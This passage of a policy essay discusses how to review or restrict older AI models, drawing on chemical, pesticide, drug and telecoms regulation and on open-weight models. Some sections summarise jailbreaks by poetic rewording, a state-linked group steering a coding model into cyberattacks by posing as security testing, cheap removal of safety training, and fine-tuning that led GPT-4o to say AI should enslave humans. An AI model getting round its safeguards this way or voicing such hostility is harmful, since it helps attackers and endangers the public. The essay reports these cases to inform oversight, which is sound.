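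Since the 2016 reform, EPA has had to rank old chemicals, evaluate the most worrying ones within three and a half years, and restrict any that pose an unreasonable risk. It can't consider cost when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable. EPA's *Ongoing and Completed Chemical Risk Evaluations under TSCA* listed 38 chemicals in October 2026.

| Stage reached by October 2026 | Chemicals |
|---|---|
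| Final evaluation and final restrictions | 5 |
| Final evaluation, no final restrictions yet | 17 |
| Draft evaluation | 10 |
| Earlier stages | 6 |

EPA began 22 of these evaluations in December 2019, so they were due by June 2023. It finished the first in September 2024 and had finished 12 by October 2026.

The restrictions can also be overturned or changed. National Law Review's *Recent Federal Developments for October 2026* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a federal appeals court cancelled the one on methylene chloride, a solvent, along with the finding of risk behind it. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* says EPA plans to amend two of the other four. EPA funds part of this work with industry fees. Its authority to charge them was due to lapse on 30 September 2026, but Congress extended it four weeks before that date, according to Bergeson (2026), in *Continuing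 Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*.

EPA has completed 22 evaluations in about ten years. If only 1 percent of the original 62,000 chemicals needed one, the work would take about 280 years at that rate. The risk falls faster than the number of chemicals left to evaluate, because EPA starts with those that concern it most and companies no longer make many of the others, but each chemical stays on the market until EPA reaches it.

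### Drugs approved for safety alone

From 1938, American companies had to show that a new drug was safe, but they didn't have to show that it worked. Congress added that requirement in 1962 and, after a two-year grace period, applied it to drugs approved since 1938. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) didn't have the staff to check thousands of products, so in 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences, which set up 30 panels of outside experts to judge the evidence.

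By 1984, the FDA had dealt with nearly all of the 3,443 products in the review. It found 2,225 effective and 1,051 ineffective, and 167 were still pending. Almost a third of the drugs had therefore been on sale for decades without good evidence that they worked. The slow pace left patients taking ineffective drugs for longer, and in 1972 a court ordered the FDA to speed up after public health groups sued.

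The FDA still got through far more products than EPA has, partly because companies had to prove that their drugs worked. In 1973, the Supreme Court let the FDA withdraw a drug without a hearing if its maker couldn't point to any well-controlled study. The FDA also applied its finding on one drug to identical and closely related ones. Its task was somewhat easier than EPA's, though, because whether a drug works for a stated illness is a narrower question than whether a chemical is safe in all its uses.

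An AI developer is in a similar position to a drug company because it has the model, the usage records and the engineers. If the regulator has to prove that an old model is dangerous, it must first get access to all of these from the developer.

### Pesticides and the fifteen-year cycle

In 1988, Congress told EPA to re-examine pesticides registered before November 1984, with a target of about nine years. EPA sorted their ingredients into 613 cases. Companies had to pay fees and promise to supply missing studies, or they could lose their registrations. Companies dropped 229 cases, often because the studies would have cost more than the product was worth. EPA decided the other 384 and finished in 2008, about 11 years late.

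In a second round, EPA reviews every pesticide every 15 years. The first deadline, for 726 cases, was 1 October 2022. EPA's *Pesticide Registration Review Deadline* (2022) reported just before that date that EPA had issued 151 final decisions and 431 interim ones, which left 144 cases with neither. EPA missed the deadline, but its interim decisions still removed a good deal of danger. Companies had to change their labels to protect people and wildlife, and in 140 cases the pesticide lost some or all of its permitted uses.

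Final decisions take longer because EPA must also check the effects on endangered species. EPA says the whole process for one ingredient typically takes at least four years and sometimes more than 12. It also blamed delays on lawsuits, late data from companies and the urgent approval of disinfectants during the pandemic.

Congress moved the deadline to 1 October 2026. In April 2026, the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, counted roughly 150 final decisions, about as many as in 2022, in its press release *Opposition Grows to Farm Bill Provision That Postpones Overdue Pesticide Safety Reviews* (2026). The group wants stricter rules, but National Law Review's article for industry lawyers, *EPA Announces the Availability of the Final 4-CPA Registration Review Decision* (2026), also says that EPA has completed few reviews and needs another extension.

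The House of Representatives had already passed a farm bill, 224 to 200, that kept the section that would move the deadline to 2031. Common Dreams' *Despite Defeat of Pesticide Liability Shield* (2026) lists the pesticide sections that members removed. By November, a new 2032 deadline was under discussion, according to National Law Review's *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (2026).

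Manufacturers lose nothing when a deadline is missed. By law, EPA can cancel a pesticide only through a separate procedure, as Mondaq explains, so the product stays on sale under its current label. A company that expects new restrictions may even benefit from sending its data late.

EPA also has fewer people for the work. Its pesticide office had more than 900 staff in 2004 and 520 in 2026, according to the Center for Biological Diversity. EPA's *FY 2025 Pesticide Registration Improvement Act (PRIA) Annual Report* (2026) says Congress gave the pesticide programme about $138 million that year, $28 million less than the fee law assumes. The office was late in completing 65 percent of applications for new or changed products, which need the same scientists as the reviews of old pesticides.

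The campaign group proposes that Congress extend the deadline by only one year at a time, and only if EPA makes progress on the most dangerous products. EPA would have to finish at least 100 ingredients a year. The 726 cases cover more than 1,100 ingredients, so the remainder would take about nine years.

### Water permits that outlive their expiry date

Under the Clean Water Act, a factory or power plant needs a permit to discharge waste into a river, and the permit lasts at most five years. The owner must apply for a new permit at least 180 days before the current one expires. If the owner applies on time and the agency is late, the current permit usually continues until the agency decides.

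Merrimack Station, a coal plant in New Hampshire, got a five-year Clean Water Act permit in 1992. EPA didn't issue the next one until 2020, and the plant legally ran on the expired permit's terms in the meantime. The delay matters because an owner who follows the permit is generally treated as following the Act, even if newer standards are stricter.

The rule is fair to an owner who has done everything on time, but it turns an expiring approval into a permanent one whenever the agency is busy. A legislature could let a late approval continue on narrower terms. For example, the developer of an old AI model might keep serving current customers but have to stop accepting new ones six months after the approval's expiry date, which would give the developer a reason to want the regulator to finish its review.

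Many water permits also contain reopeners, which let an agency change a permit before it expires if, for example, new information would have justified different terms at the start. The agency can then deal with an urgent problem without waiting for the five-year term to end, though it still needs staff to revise the permit.

### Reopening approvals for cameras and radios

Companies need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to sell most electronic devices that use or emit radio signals in the United States. In November 2022, the FCC stopped authorising equipment on its Covered List. The list names products, including some made by the Chinese companies Huawei and Hikvision, that Congress or a security agency considers an unacceptable risk to national security. But companies could still import and sell models that the FCC had already authorised. The FCC acknowledged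 this when it decided to close the gap.

The FCC's *Second Report and Order and Second Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025) created a reopener that lets the agency stop the import and sale of an older device without cancelling its authorisation, so people who own one can keep using it. The rule took effect on 26 December 2025.

The FCC used it within months. On 27 March 2026, it proposed a ban on older equipment added to the list by the end of 2024, and allowed at least 30 days for comments. It adopted the ban on 26 June in a notice from two of its offices, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology* (2026).

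The process took three months because the FCC didn't have to prove the danger again. Its rules required the two offices to give "particular weight" to the earlier security findings, and no commenter disputed them. Shops and installers objected to the cost. One reported $500,000 of Hikvision inventory, and another said all its revenue came from Hikvision products. The FCC replied that other suppliers were available and that security outweighed these losses.

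The ban was to start ten days after official publication. Telecoms companies had asked for a longer transition, but the FCC feared that importers would use the time to flood the market. AI developers might similarly rush to release models before a cut-off date.

The ban covers some cameras and radios only for certain purposes, such as public safety, so shops can still sell them for other uses. A court had rejected the FCC's definition of critical infrastructure, and the FCC suspended that part of the ban until it adopts a new definition. Hikvision has challenged the reopener in court.

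A fast procedure can also be unfair to a company with a good defence. Hytera, which makes two-way radios, argued that the list didn't cover its kind of equipment, and wanted a procedure for making that case. The FCC rejected the argument as outside the scope of its proposal. An AI law that relies on an earlier finding should let the developer show that the finding doesn't apply to its model, or that a new safeguard has removed the danger.

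### Why a model's risk changes after release

A model's weights can stay the same, just as a chemical's properties are the same in 2026 as they were in 1976, but people keep finding new ways to use the model.

New tools can make an unchanged model more capable. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang and colleagues let a coding agent rewrite its own tools and instructions while the underlying model stayed fixed. The share of real programming problems the agent solved in a test set rose from 20 to 50 percent. None of the problems involved attacks, but better tools for editing files and checking work would also help a hacker. A test at release with the original tools would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

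New kinds of prompts can defeat a model's existing safeguards. Bisconti and colleagues (2025) rewrote dangerous requests as poems and tried them on 25 models from several companies. Their 20 hand-written poems got harmful answers 62 percent of the time on average. The exact figure is uncertain because there were so few poems, but anyone who reads the paper could immediately try the same method on an older model.

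Further training can add risks that nobody expected. In 2024, OpenAI began letting customers train their own versions of GPT-4o. In February 2025, Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that after they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, it gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 percent of a chosen set of questions unrelated to code. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers to those questions. A reviewer in 2024 would have had little reason to look for this effect, even though customers could already train the model.

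Criminals and spies also find new uses. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool to attack about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The attackers split the work into small tasks and told the model it was helping with a security test. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Some security researchers doubted that estimate because the company published few technical details, but the attackers had clearly found a use that the company's safeguards hadn't stopped.

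The right form of review depends on how the risk appears. An attack like this one calls for a reopener, because a review two years later would be too late. Gradual improvements in tools may never produce a single event that triggers a reopener, so a regulator needs a scheduled test to notice them. That test should use the best tools available on the day, including those from other companies.

### Continuous assessment under EU law

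Under the EU AI Act, providers of models with systemic risk are expected to keep assessing and reducing those risks throughout a model's life. A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which most leading developers have signed, sets out specific steps for doing this. A company that signs must review its overall safety framework at least every 12 months and write a report on each model explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable.

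The company has to update that report whenever it has reasonable grounds to think the explanation no longer holds. The code's examples include new tools, further training, a serious incident and better ways of drawing out a model's abilities, which cover all four kinds of change described above. If the company itself changes the model in one of these ways, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version.

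A company also has to update its report every six months, but only for its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's abilities, behaviour and tools haven't changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. An old model therefore usually stops getting six-month updates once the company releases a more capable one. After that, the old model's safety depends on the company noticing a problem and judging it serious enough for a new report, and a company that earns little from the model has little reason to check it carefully.

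Providers send these reports to the European Commission through the same online channel as notices of serious incidents, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission can therefore compare one company's report with incidents at others. For example, if three developers report the same kind of attack, it can ask a fourth whether its older models are vulnerable too.

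### The Commission's power to restrict or recall a model

The Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information from a provider and test the model itself or through outside experts. It can require the provider to reduce a risk, but only if the test has raised a serious and well-supported concern about systemic risk in the EU. Where necessary, it can make the provider restrict the model, withdraw it from sale or recall it. The Act calls these measures requests, but a provider that refuses one can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

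Together, these powers are a reopener. The Act's scientific panel can prompt the Commission to act, but no rule requires the Commission to review any particular model by a set date, and a model stays on sale if the Commission does nothing.

In the first four months, the Commission doesn't appear to have used its power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This is weak evidence of how willing it is to act, since an investigation could easily take longer and developers often agree to changes before a regulator orders them.

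It is also unclear whether the Commission can use these powers on a model released before August 2025. The provider could argue that it has until August 2027 to comply with the Act, so there is nothing to enforce yet. The Commission could reply that the extra time applies only to the provider's duties, and that its power to restrict a dangerous model doesn't depend on a breach. The Commission's reading fits the text reasonably well, because the article on restriction and recall doesn't mention a breach. But a court might hesitate to let the Commission use its strongest power against a provider still in its transition period.

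The gap is larger for exempt high-risk systems. For example, national authorities seem unable to recall an older CV-screening tool under the Act while it remains exempt, unless it breaks one of the bans. They might use equality or data protection law instead.

If the Commission has designated a model as having systemic risk, the provider can request a reassessment after six months and every six months after that. The provider has to give detailed and new reasons. The review can only lift the heavier duties or leave them in place. Nobody outside the company has a matching right to request a reassessment of an older model that the Commission never designated.

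### When the standard rises and the model stays the same

A provider's best new reason may be that newer models have overtaken its own, because the European Commission ties systemic risk to the most advanced models.

Suppose the Commission counts a model as advanced if it scores within 15 points of the leader on a test of hacking skill. In 2027, the leader scores 70 and Alder, the fictional model from the earlier example, scores 60, so the heavier duties apply to Alder. In 2029, the leader scores 95. Alder now scores 66 because people have built better tools for it. It has become more dangerous, but it is 29 points behind the leader, so its developer can ask to be released from those duties.

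There is a sensible argument for granting this if hackers can use the model that scores 95. They would then have no need for Alder, so restricting it would prevent few attacks, and the regulator could spend the time on the leading model instead. But if every newer model has filters that block attacks and Alder's developer is allowed to switch its filters off, Alder becomes the best choice for a hacker even though it is old.

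A fixed minimum would solve most of this. The rule could keep the duties in place for any model that scores at least 50, whatever the leading model scores. The Commission would have to revisit that number too, because banks and hospitals improve their defences. Once they have fixed the flaws that a model with a score of 60 can find, the Commission could raise the minimum. It would then release old models from the duties because they had become less dangerous, rather than because other models had become more capable.

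### Eighty models and ten reviews a year

All scheduled reviews depend on the regulator's capacity. If 80 older models need a review and the regulator can complete 10 a year, the last developer waits eight years. Most hosted models would leave the market before they were reviewed. If developers add 15 models a year to the list, the queue grows by five a year.

Suppose ten of the 80 models each cause $12 million a year of harm that a review would prevent, and the other 70 each cause $1 million. The regulator finishes each year's reviews at the end of the year. The table compares several ways to deal with the queue.

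| Method | Years to finish | Preventable harm before review | Years off the market, all models combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 8 | $855 million | 0 |
| Most harmful first | 8 | $470 million | 0 |
| Similar models in groups | 4 | $475 million | 0 |
| Groups, most harmful first | 4 | $310 million | 0 |
| Random order, approval lapses after two years without a review | 8 | $356 million | 210 |

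If the regulator knows which ten models are the worst, ranking gets them reviewed in the first year, although the whole queue takes just as long to clear. If a quick screening test finds only five of them and the other five wait in random order, the harm is $690 million. Ranking can also leave a model at the bottom of the list forever if more urgent ones keep arriving, so every model should have a review deadline.

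For the grouped rows, suppose four related models share each review and reviewing a group takes twice as long as reviewing a single model, so the regulator finishes five groups, or 20 models, a year. For the second-to-last row, suppose also that the ten worst models are all in the first five groups. Grouping works well for versions from the same main training run, which the Commission already treats as one model. But a version with extra training or fewer filters may be much more dangerous than the rest, so the regulator should test the riskiest version in each group and ask the developer to list the differences.

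Letting approvals lapse after two years prevents a lot of harm but takes many models off the market. By then the regulator has reviewed 20 models, and the other 60 become unavailable for one to six years each, a total of 210 years. Compared with reviewing models in random order with no lapse, this prevents $499 million of harm, or about $2.4 million for each year that a model is unavailable. If an average model is worth more than that per year to its users and developer, over and above its replacement, the lapse does more harm than good. If the regulator has already dealt with the ten most harmful models, the lapse prevents only $1 million of harm for each year that a model is unavailable, because the remaining models are less harmful.

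If a regulator's delays would force 60 useful models off the market, lawmakers would probably extend the deadline, as the EU did for medical devices.

The lapse works better as a penalty for developers who do nothing. A developer that sent a complete file on time would keep its approval while it waited for review. Under the American pesticide law of 1988, companies dropped 37 percent of the cases once they had to pay fees and promise studies. If AI developers dropped the same share, 30 of the 80 models would leave the queue, and reviewing the other 50 would take five years. The regulator could publish the submitted files so customers and outside researchers could look for problems before the official review.

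### The effect on investment

Developers object that open-ended review makes investment risky. A company can plan for a known deadline more easily than for a regulator that may change the terms at any time. Its customers face the same uncertainty. A hospital, for example, might hesitate to build its booking system on a model that could be withdrawn within months.

The size of this effect depends on the product. Model A from the earlier examples cost $150 million to train and earns $10 million a month, for a profit of $90 million over a 24-month life. If a regulator withdrew it halfway through, the company would lose $120 million of revenue, so the investment is still profitable on average unless the chance of withdrawal is above 75 percent. A small company's diagnostic tool might cost $25 million and earn $3 million a year for ten years, a profit of only $5 million. Withdrawal after three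 years would lose the company $21 million of revenue, so a 24 percent chance of it is enough to make the project unprofitable on average. Investors who dislike risk would decline to invest at lower probabilities in both cases.

Some evidence suggests that promising not to reopen approvals encourages people to apply for them. Under the US Endangered Species Act, landowners can get permission for work that harms a protected species if they follow an approved conservation plan. The government approved only 14 plans between 1982 and 1992. In 1994, it announced a "no surprises" policy, promising not to demand more land or money from landowners if conditions changed unexpectedly. It approved hundreds of plans over the following decade, though other changes in the programme probably also helped. Scientists criticised the policy because it left the species to bear the risk of mistakes.

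Without a reopener, people who never agreed to the investment bear the risk that an AI model turns out to be dangerous. Developers do face uncertainty under a reopener, but the regulator doesn't create most of it. According to Kaplow's argument, that uncertainty also gives developers a reason to look for dangerous uses before release.

A legislature can also keep reviews but make them less frightening. It can list the events that reopen an approval, such as a serious incident, a failed safety test or a major new capability. It can require the regulator to try a filter or an access limit before ordering a withdrawal, except in an emergency. In the diagnostic tool example, an added filter that cost $200,000 a year would reduce the profit by $1.4 million over the last seven years, and the project would still be worthwhile.

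The regulator could also promise a quiet period of 12 months after a completed review, when it would act only on a serious incident or on new evidence of a risk to many lives. The hospital could then plan its work for the year, and the developer would have a reason to ask for a review early.

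## Models whose weights are already public

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

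People who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep running and copying it, whatever the developer or a regulator decides. A law can still end the model's exemption for companies that run or distribute it, but not for every copy.

### What the original developer can and can't do

The developer can delete the weights from its own page, publish a safer version, warn users about a new danger, and add filters to any service it runs. It can also publish a filter for others to install. But it can't control downloaded copies or see how people use them.

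Changing the licence helps only with future models. Under Apache 2.0, a common licence for open models, the developer permanently permits people to use the model. The developer can set stricter terms for its next model, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports that some new Chinese licences make large commercial users negotiate a separate agreement. A licence can include proportionate safety restrictions and still count as open source for the European Commission, but a criminal with a private copy of the model can ignore them.

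These limits weaken all four ways to end an exemption. A downloaded copy runs the same after a deadline as before it. Under a retrofit duty, the developer can publish a version with more safety training, but users can keep the old one or strip the training out of the new one. The House committee puts the cost of removing the safeguards from the Chinese developer Zhipu's newest model at a few thousand dollars. The cost can be far lower. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples for less than 20 cents. They used OpenAI's retraining service, which OpenAI could close, but nobody can stop users from retraining a copy they have downloaded.

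A scale trigger misses private use because nobody can count it. Reassessment is easier, since a regulator can download the model and test it without the developer's help. But if the model fails, the regulator can't restrict copies already downloaded. In September and October 2026, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House committee. If the attacker used a private copy, a regulator couldn't have switched it off by reopening the model's approval.

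### Where people run open models

Nobody has measured how much use of open models happens on hosting companies' servers and how much on private machines. The best recent figure comes from OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to many models. Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that 60 percent of OpenRouter's American token requests in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

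That figure shows how popular open models are with OpenRouter's customers, who may care more about price than most users do. It doesn't measure the share of open-model use that goes through hosts, because OpenRouter doesn't record the use of private copies. Download counts don't measure that share either, because one download may serve a single student or a thousand servers, and automated systems often download the same file repeatedly.

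Some evidence suggests that private use is easy and that companies widely adapt open models. According to Gomes, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, held more than two million by 2025, many of them adapted by users from other models. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed versions on ordinary computers. But Airbnb told Reuters that it runs the few Chinese models it uses only through approved American service providers, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, though one company's practice isn't enough to estimate how common this is nationally.

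The share of use that a rule for hosts would cover depends heavily on the missing figure for private use. Suppose hosts process 100 billion tokens a month for an old open model. The rule would cover 80 percent of use if private users process another 25 billion, but only 20 percent if they process 400 billion. In both cases it would probably cover a smaller share of harm, because someone planning a crime has the strongest reason to run a private copy.

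### Who can still carry a duty

| Who | Possible duty | Share of use it might reach | How people could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting companies | Filter requests and answers, watch for misuse, and stop serving a model that fails a safety test | All use on their servers; nobody has measured the total | Moving to a foreign host, a rented bare server or a private machine |
| Download sites | Remove unsafe versions and warn people who downloaded them | New downloads from the site, but no existing copies | Using another site, or uploading a slightly altered file under a new name |
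| Businesses that sell services built on the model | Add safeguards to the service and disclose which model it uses | All use through those services; no total exists | Concealing the model or selling from abroad |
| People who release modified versions | Repeat a standard safety test and publish the result | Use of versions with an identifiable publisher; no estimate exists | Publishing anonymously |

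Duties are most useful when they fall on hosting companies, which can install almost any safeguard that runs alongside the model. Because hosts also hold the weights, they can train filters that read the model's internal signals and need little compute. Even Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes ineffective export controls, argues that firms providing access to models are often best positioned to act. The law needs to define "host" carefully, because a company that rents out bare servers, unlike one that sells answers from a named model, usually doesn't know which models are running on them. Requiring it to find out would mean inspecting its customers' private work.

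Download sites can recognise exact copies of a model by their hash, a short code calculated from the file. Uren mentions that DoorDash already checks its model files this way. But changing even one of a model's billions of weights gives the file a completely different hash. Sites could also search for near-copies, but they might then block harmless versions. Requiring sites to run these checks would be a new duty in the EU, because the European Commission treats whoever uploads a model as its provider, not the site that stores it.

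Businesses that sell finished services already have some duties whichever model they use, such as the EU's marking rule. A duty to name the model would also help regulators measure how widely it is used, since it can otherwise be hard to tell which model a product is built on. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports, for example, that Anysphere built Composer 2, the coding model in its product Cursor, on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. According to Hindustan Times, the Trump administration has considered a naming duty for Chinese models, to discourage companies from using them.

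These businesses could also take over duties that regulators cannot enforce against the original developer. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU from its model's distribution, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU becomes the model's provider. Lawmakers could extend this approach to models whose developers have gone out of business, but they would have to limit it to duties the company selling the product can perform.

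Liability for damage gives businesses another reason to add safeguards. Gomes points out that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and doesn't require victims to prove negligence. The directive exempts free software supplied outside commercial activity, but not paid products that contain it. However, it applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

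People who release modified versions are harder to regulate. The Commission's criterion for modifiers is based on how much computing they used, and removing safeguards takes very little, so Gomes concludes that it can miss the most dangerous changes. A law could instead cover anyone who publishes a version with weaker safeguards, however little computing they used. Some people weaken safeguards by accident while training a model on a new subject, so a short safety test before publication would help even careful developers. The test wouldn't stop someone who publishes anonymously.

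### The machine-gun freeze of 1986

American gun law shows how a permanent exemption can work without letting the number of exempt items grow. Owners have had to register machine guns with the federal government since 1934. The Firearm Owners Protection Act, which took effect on 19 May 1986, barred civilians from owning any machine gun that wasn't lawfully in someone's possession before that date. Owners of registered guns could keep them or, with federal approval, sell them to other civilians.

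That exemption has no end date, but the number of exempt guns can only fall. In 2016, the federal firearms agency, the ATF, counted about 176,000 of them. Because the supply can't grow, a rifle that cost around $1,000 in 1986 can now cost tens of thousands. Manufacturers foresaw this and rushed to register more guns in the weeks before the law took effect.

Registered machine guns are very rarely used in crimes. This was already true before the 1986 freeze, so the register and the checks on buyers probably contribute more to this than the freeze does.

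The freeze depends on the register because an owner must be able to prove that a gun is old enough. Each gun has a serial number and the government approves each sale, so the police can check whether a particular gun is exempt. The freeze also depends on a gun being in only one place at a time, so that a sale from Ohio to Texas moves the gun without creating a second one.

Neither condition holds for a model file. A new copy is identical to one made in 2026, and both owners can run theirs at the same time. If a law exempted copies downloaded before 2028, anyone could make another in 2035 and claim it was old, and no inspector could tell the difference. Because the supply of "old" copies would be unlimited, a freeze would never make them scarce or expensive.

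The gun freeze no longer limits the supply of machine guns very well, because they have become easier to make. A small, cheap device can turn an ordinary pistol into one. The ATF recovered 5,454 of these devices between 2017 and 2021, compared with 814 in the previous five years. People import many of them and print others at home from design files. The police can still seize an unregistered device when they find one.

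Lawmakers could require a register of the companies that host models instead of a register of every copy. Each host could declare which models it serves, and a regulator could check by sending test requests and inspecting billing records. This would resemble the American programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from phone networks, for which Congress provided $5 billion. The phone companies knew where that equipment was, but the House Homeland Security Committee warns that finding every renamed or adapted version of an AI model would be far harder.

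### Should existing open models stay exempt?

In 2023, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, was drafting a law that would require licences for some advanced models. A member wrote, as a personal opinion, that it would exempt existing open models because taking them back was unworkable. The group wanted to stop developers from publishing more capable models in future.

Developers can't withdraw weights once they are public, which is a good reason not to require a recall. It doesn't justify exempting a hosting company, which can add a filter to a published model as easily as to a new one. An exemption might also lead developers to rush to publish before the cut-off.

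The American government went further in August 2026, when it showed AI companies a voluntary framework for letting officials test certain models before release. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported from unnamed sources that the framework covers only closed models and that nothing in it restricts open ones after release. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that open models might still face review later if their capabilities jumped. Both reports could be right if a later review covers only new versions, but outsiders can't check because the government hasn't published the text.

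Defenders of the exclusion can reasonably argue that a pre-release test is no use for a model people have already downloaded. Joseph Hoefer, a policy adviser, told Axios that restricting the use of Chinese models was a separate fight about access and government purchasing (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). Mint reports that an order made public in October bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agency systems. Such a ban can work like a deadline for a model that is already public because the government controls its own computers.

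Critics disagree about whom the exclusion favours. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that it could give Chinese open-source companies a boost. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that smaller and open-source labs fear the opposite, that customers will prefer closed models with government approval. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban on open models but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. This would work well for future releases, but a developer can do much less about a model it published two years ago.

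Regulating hosts would reach some of those older models. In 2025, according to Axios, the administration considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Requiring a guarantee of security is unreasonable, because no filter stops every attack. A host might drop all Chinese models, even for harmless uses, rather than accept open-ended liability. Lawfare reports that by 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations had signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

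Regulators could instead check everyone who downloads a model. Just Security objects that customer checks would destroy open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States. Checks on downloads would also come too late for weights that people already have. Gomes objects more broadly that restricting access pushes people from auditable services to private machines and foreign providers. A cheap filter on a host is less likely than a ban to drive people away, because most customers would barely notice it.

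Gomes proposes regulating the hardware. New AI chips would contain tamper-resistant parts that keep signed records of large training runs and report regularly to an oversight body. The most capable models would run only on approved machines. In principle, this could cover private copies that no host sees.

But this approach exempts old chips, and Gomes accepts that these would run for years with few or no controls. He compares this to the phase-out of leaded petrol, when governments tolerated a long transition. Unlike old weights, old chips eventually wear out. It's also unclear how a chip would recognise a model that people already hold in unprotected form and can alter. Small models can run on ordinary computers, so the plan suits future frontier models better than most legacy ones.

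Governments could also abuse such chips to shut down research or computing they dislike. Gomes proposes requiring several countries to agree before anyone restricts a chip, with public logs and rules that expire unless renewed. These protections are sensible, but countries that distrust each other may never agree to them.

A simpler form of hardware control already exists. In November 2026, the American government issued rules on remote access to advanced chips and servers, as Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reports. Suppliers need permission to sell chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, and data centres must check their customers. Voice of America's *США обмежили віддалений доступ Росії та Китаю до передових чипів для суперінтелекту* puts the threshold at roughly 330 advanced Nvidia chips.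 The rules could hinder the training of new models, but an old open model often fits on a single server.

### A hosting company's choice after the deadline

Suppose an open-weight model called Rowan came out in 2026 and its developer has since closed. From 1 January 2030, a law requires every company that serves a model to the public to filter requests and watch for misuse. Anyone can still download Rowan. (Rowan, the law and the figures below are invented.)

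A hosting company earns $200,000 a month from Rowan and spends $150,000, of which $100,000 is for computing. The filter would add 7 percent, or $7,000, to the computing bill, and the staff to run it would cost $13,000. The company's profit would fall from $50,000 to $30,000, so it would keep serving Rowan. A host with a tenth of that business makes a profit of $5,000 a month. If it needed the same staff, the filter and staff would cost $13,700, and it would drop Rowan unless it could share a filter with other hosts.

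The larger host's decision also affects other people. Misuse through its service causes $100,000 of harm a month. Of this, $40,000 comes from determined criminals, who will move to private copies if the host blocks them. The filter halves the other $60,000. If the host withdraws Rowan, some ordinary customers will switch to a newer, compliant model that causes a quarter as much harm, and others will run Rowan themselves without a filter.

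| What the host does | Harm from ordinary use | Harm from determined criminals | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves Rowan without a filter | $60,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 |
| Serves Rowan with a filter | $30,000 | $40,000 | $70,000 |
| Withdraws Rowan, and 20% of ordinary use moves to private copies | $24,000 | $40,000 | $64,000 |
| Withdraws Rowan, and 40% of ordinary use moves to private copies | $33,000 | $40,000 | $73,000 |

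Withdrawal does less harm than filtering only if less than a third of ordinary use moves to private copies. No study shows what that share would be. Price would affect it, since American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, according to Uren. Customers who chose an open model to save money would have a good reason to keep a copy. The table also leaves out that withdrawal makes every customer switch.

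The law should therefore let the host keep hosting Rowan with a filter. The host should check the file's hash against the original, in case someone has uploaded a version without safety training. The host shouldn't have to supply Rowan's training records, because the only company that had them has closed.

But if a test shows that Rowan can give serious help with a biological weapon, the host should stop serving it to the public, even though the weights remain online. Some people could still run Rowan themselves, but others lack the equipment and skill to run a large model, and the host would no longer provide these.
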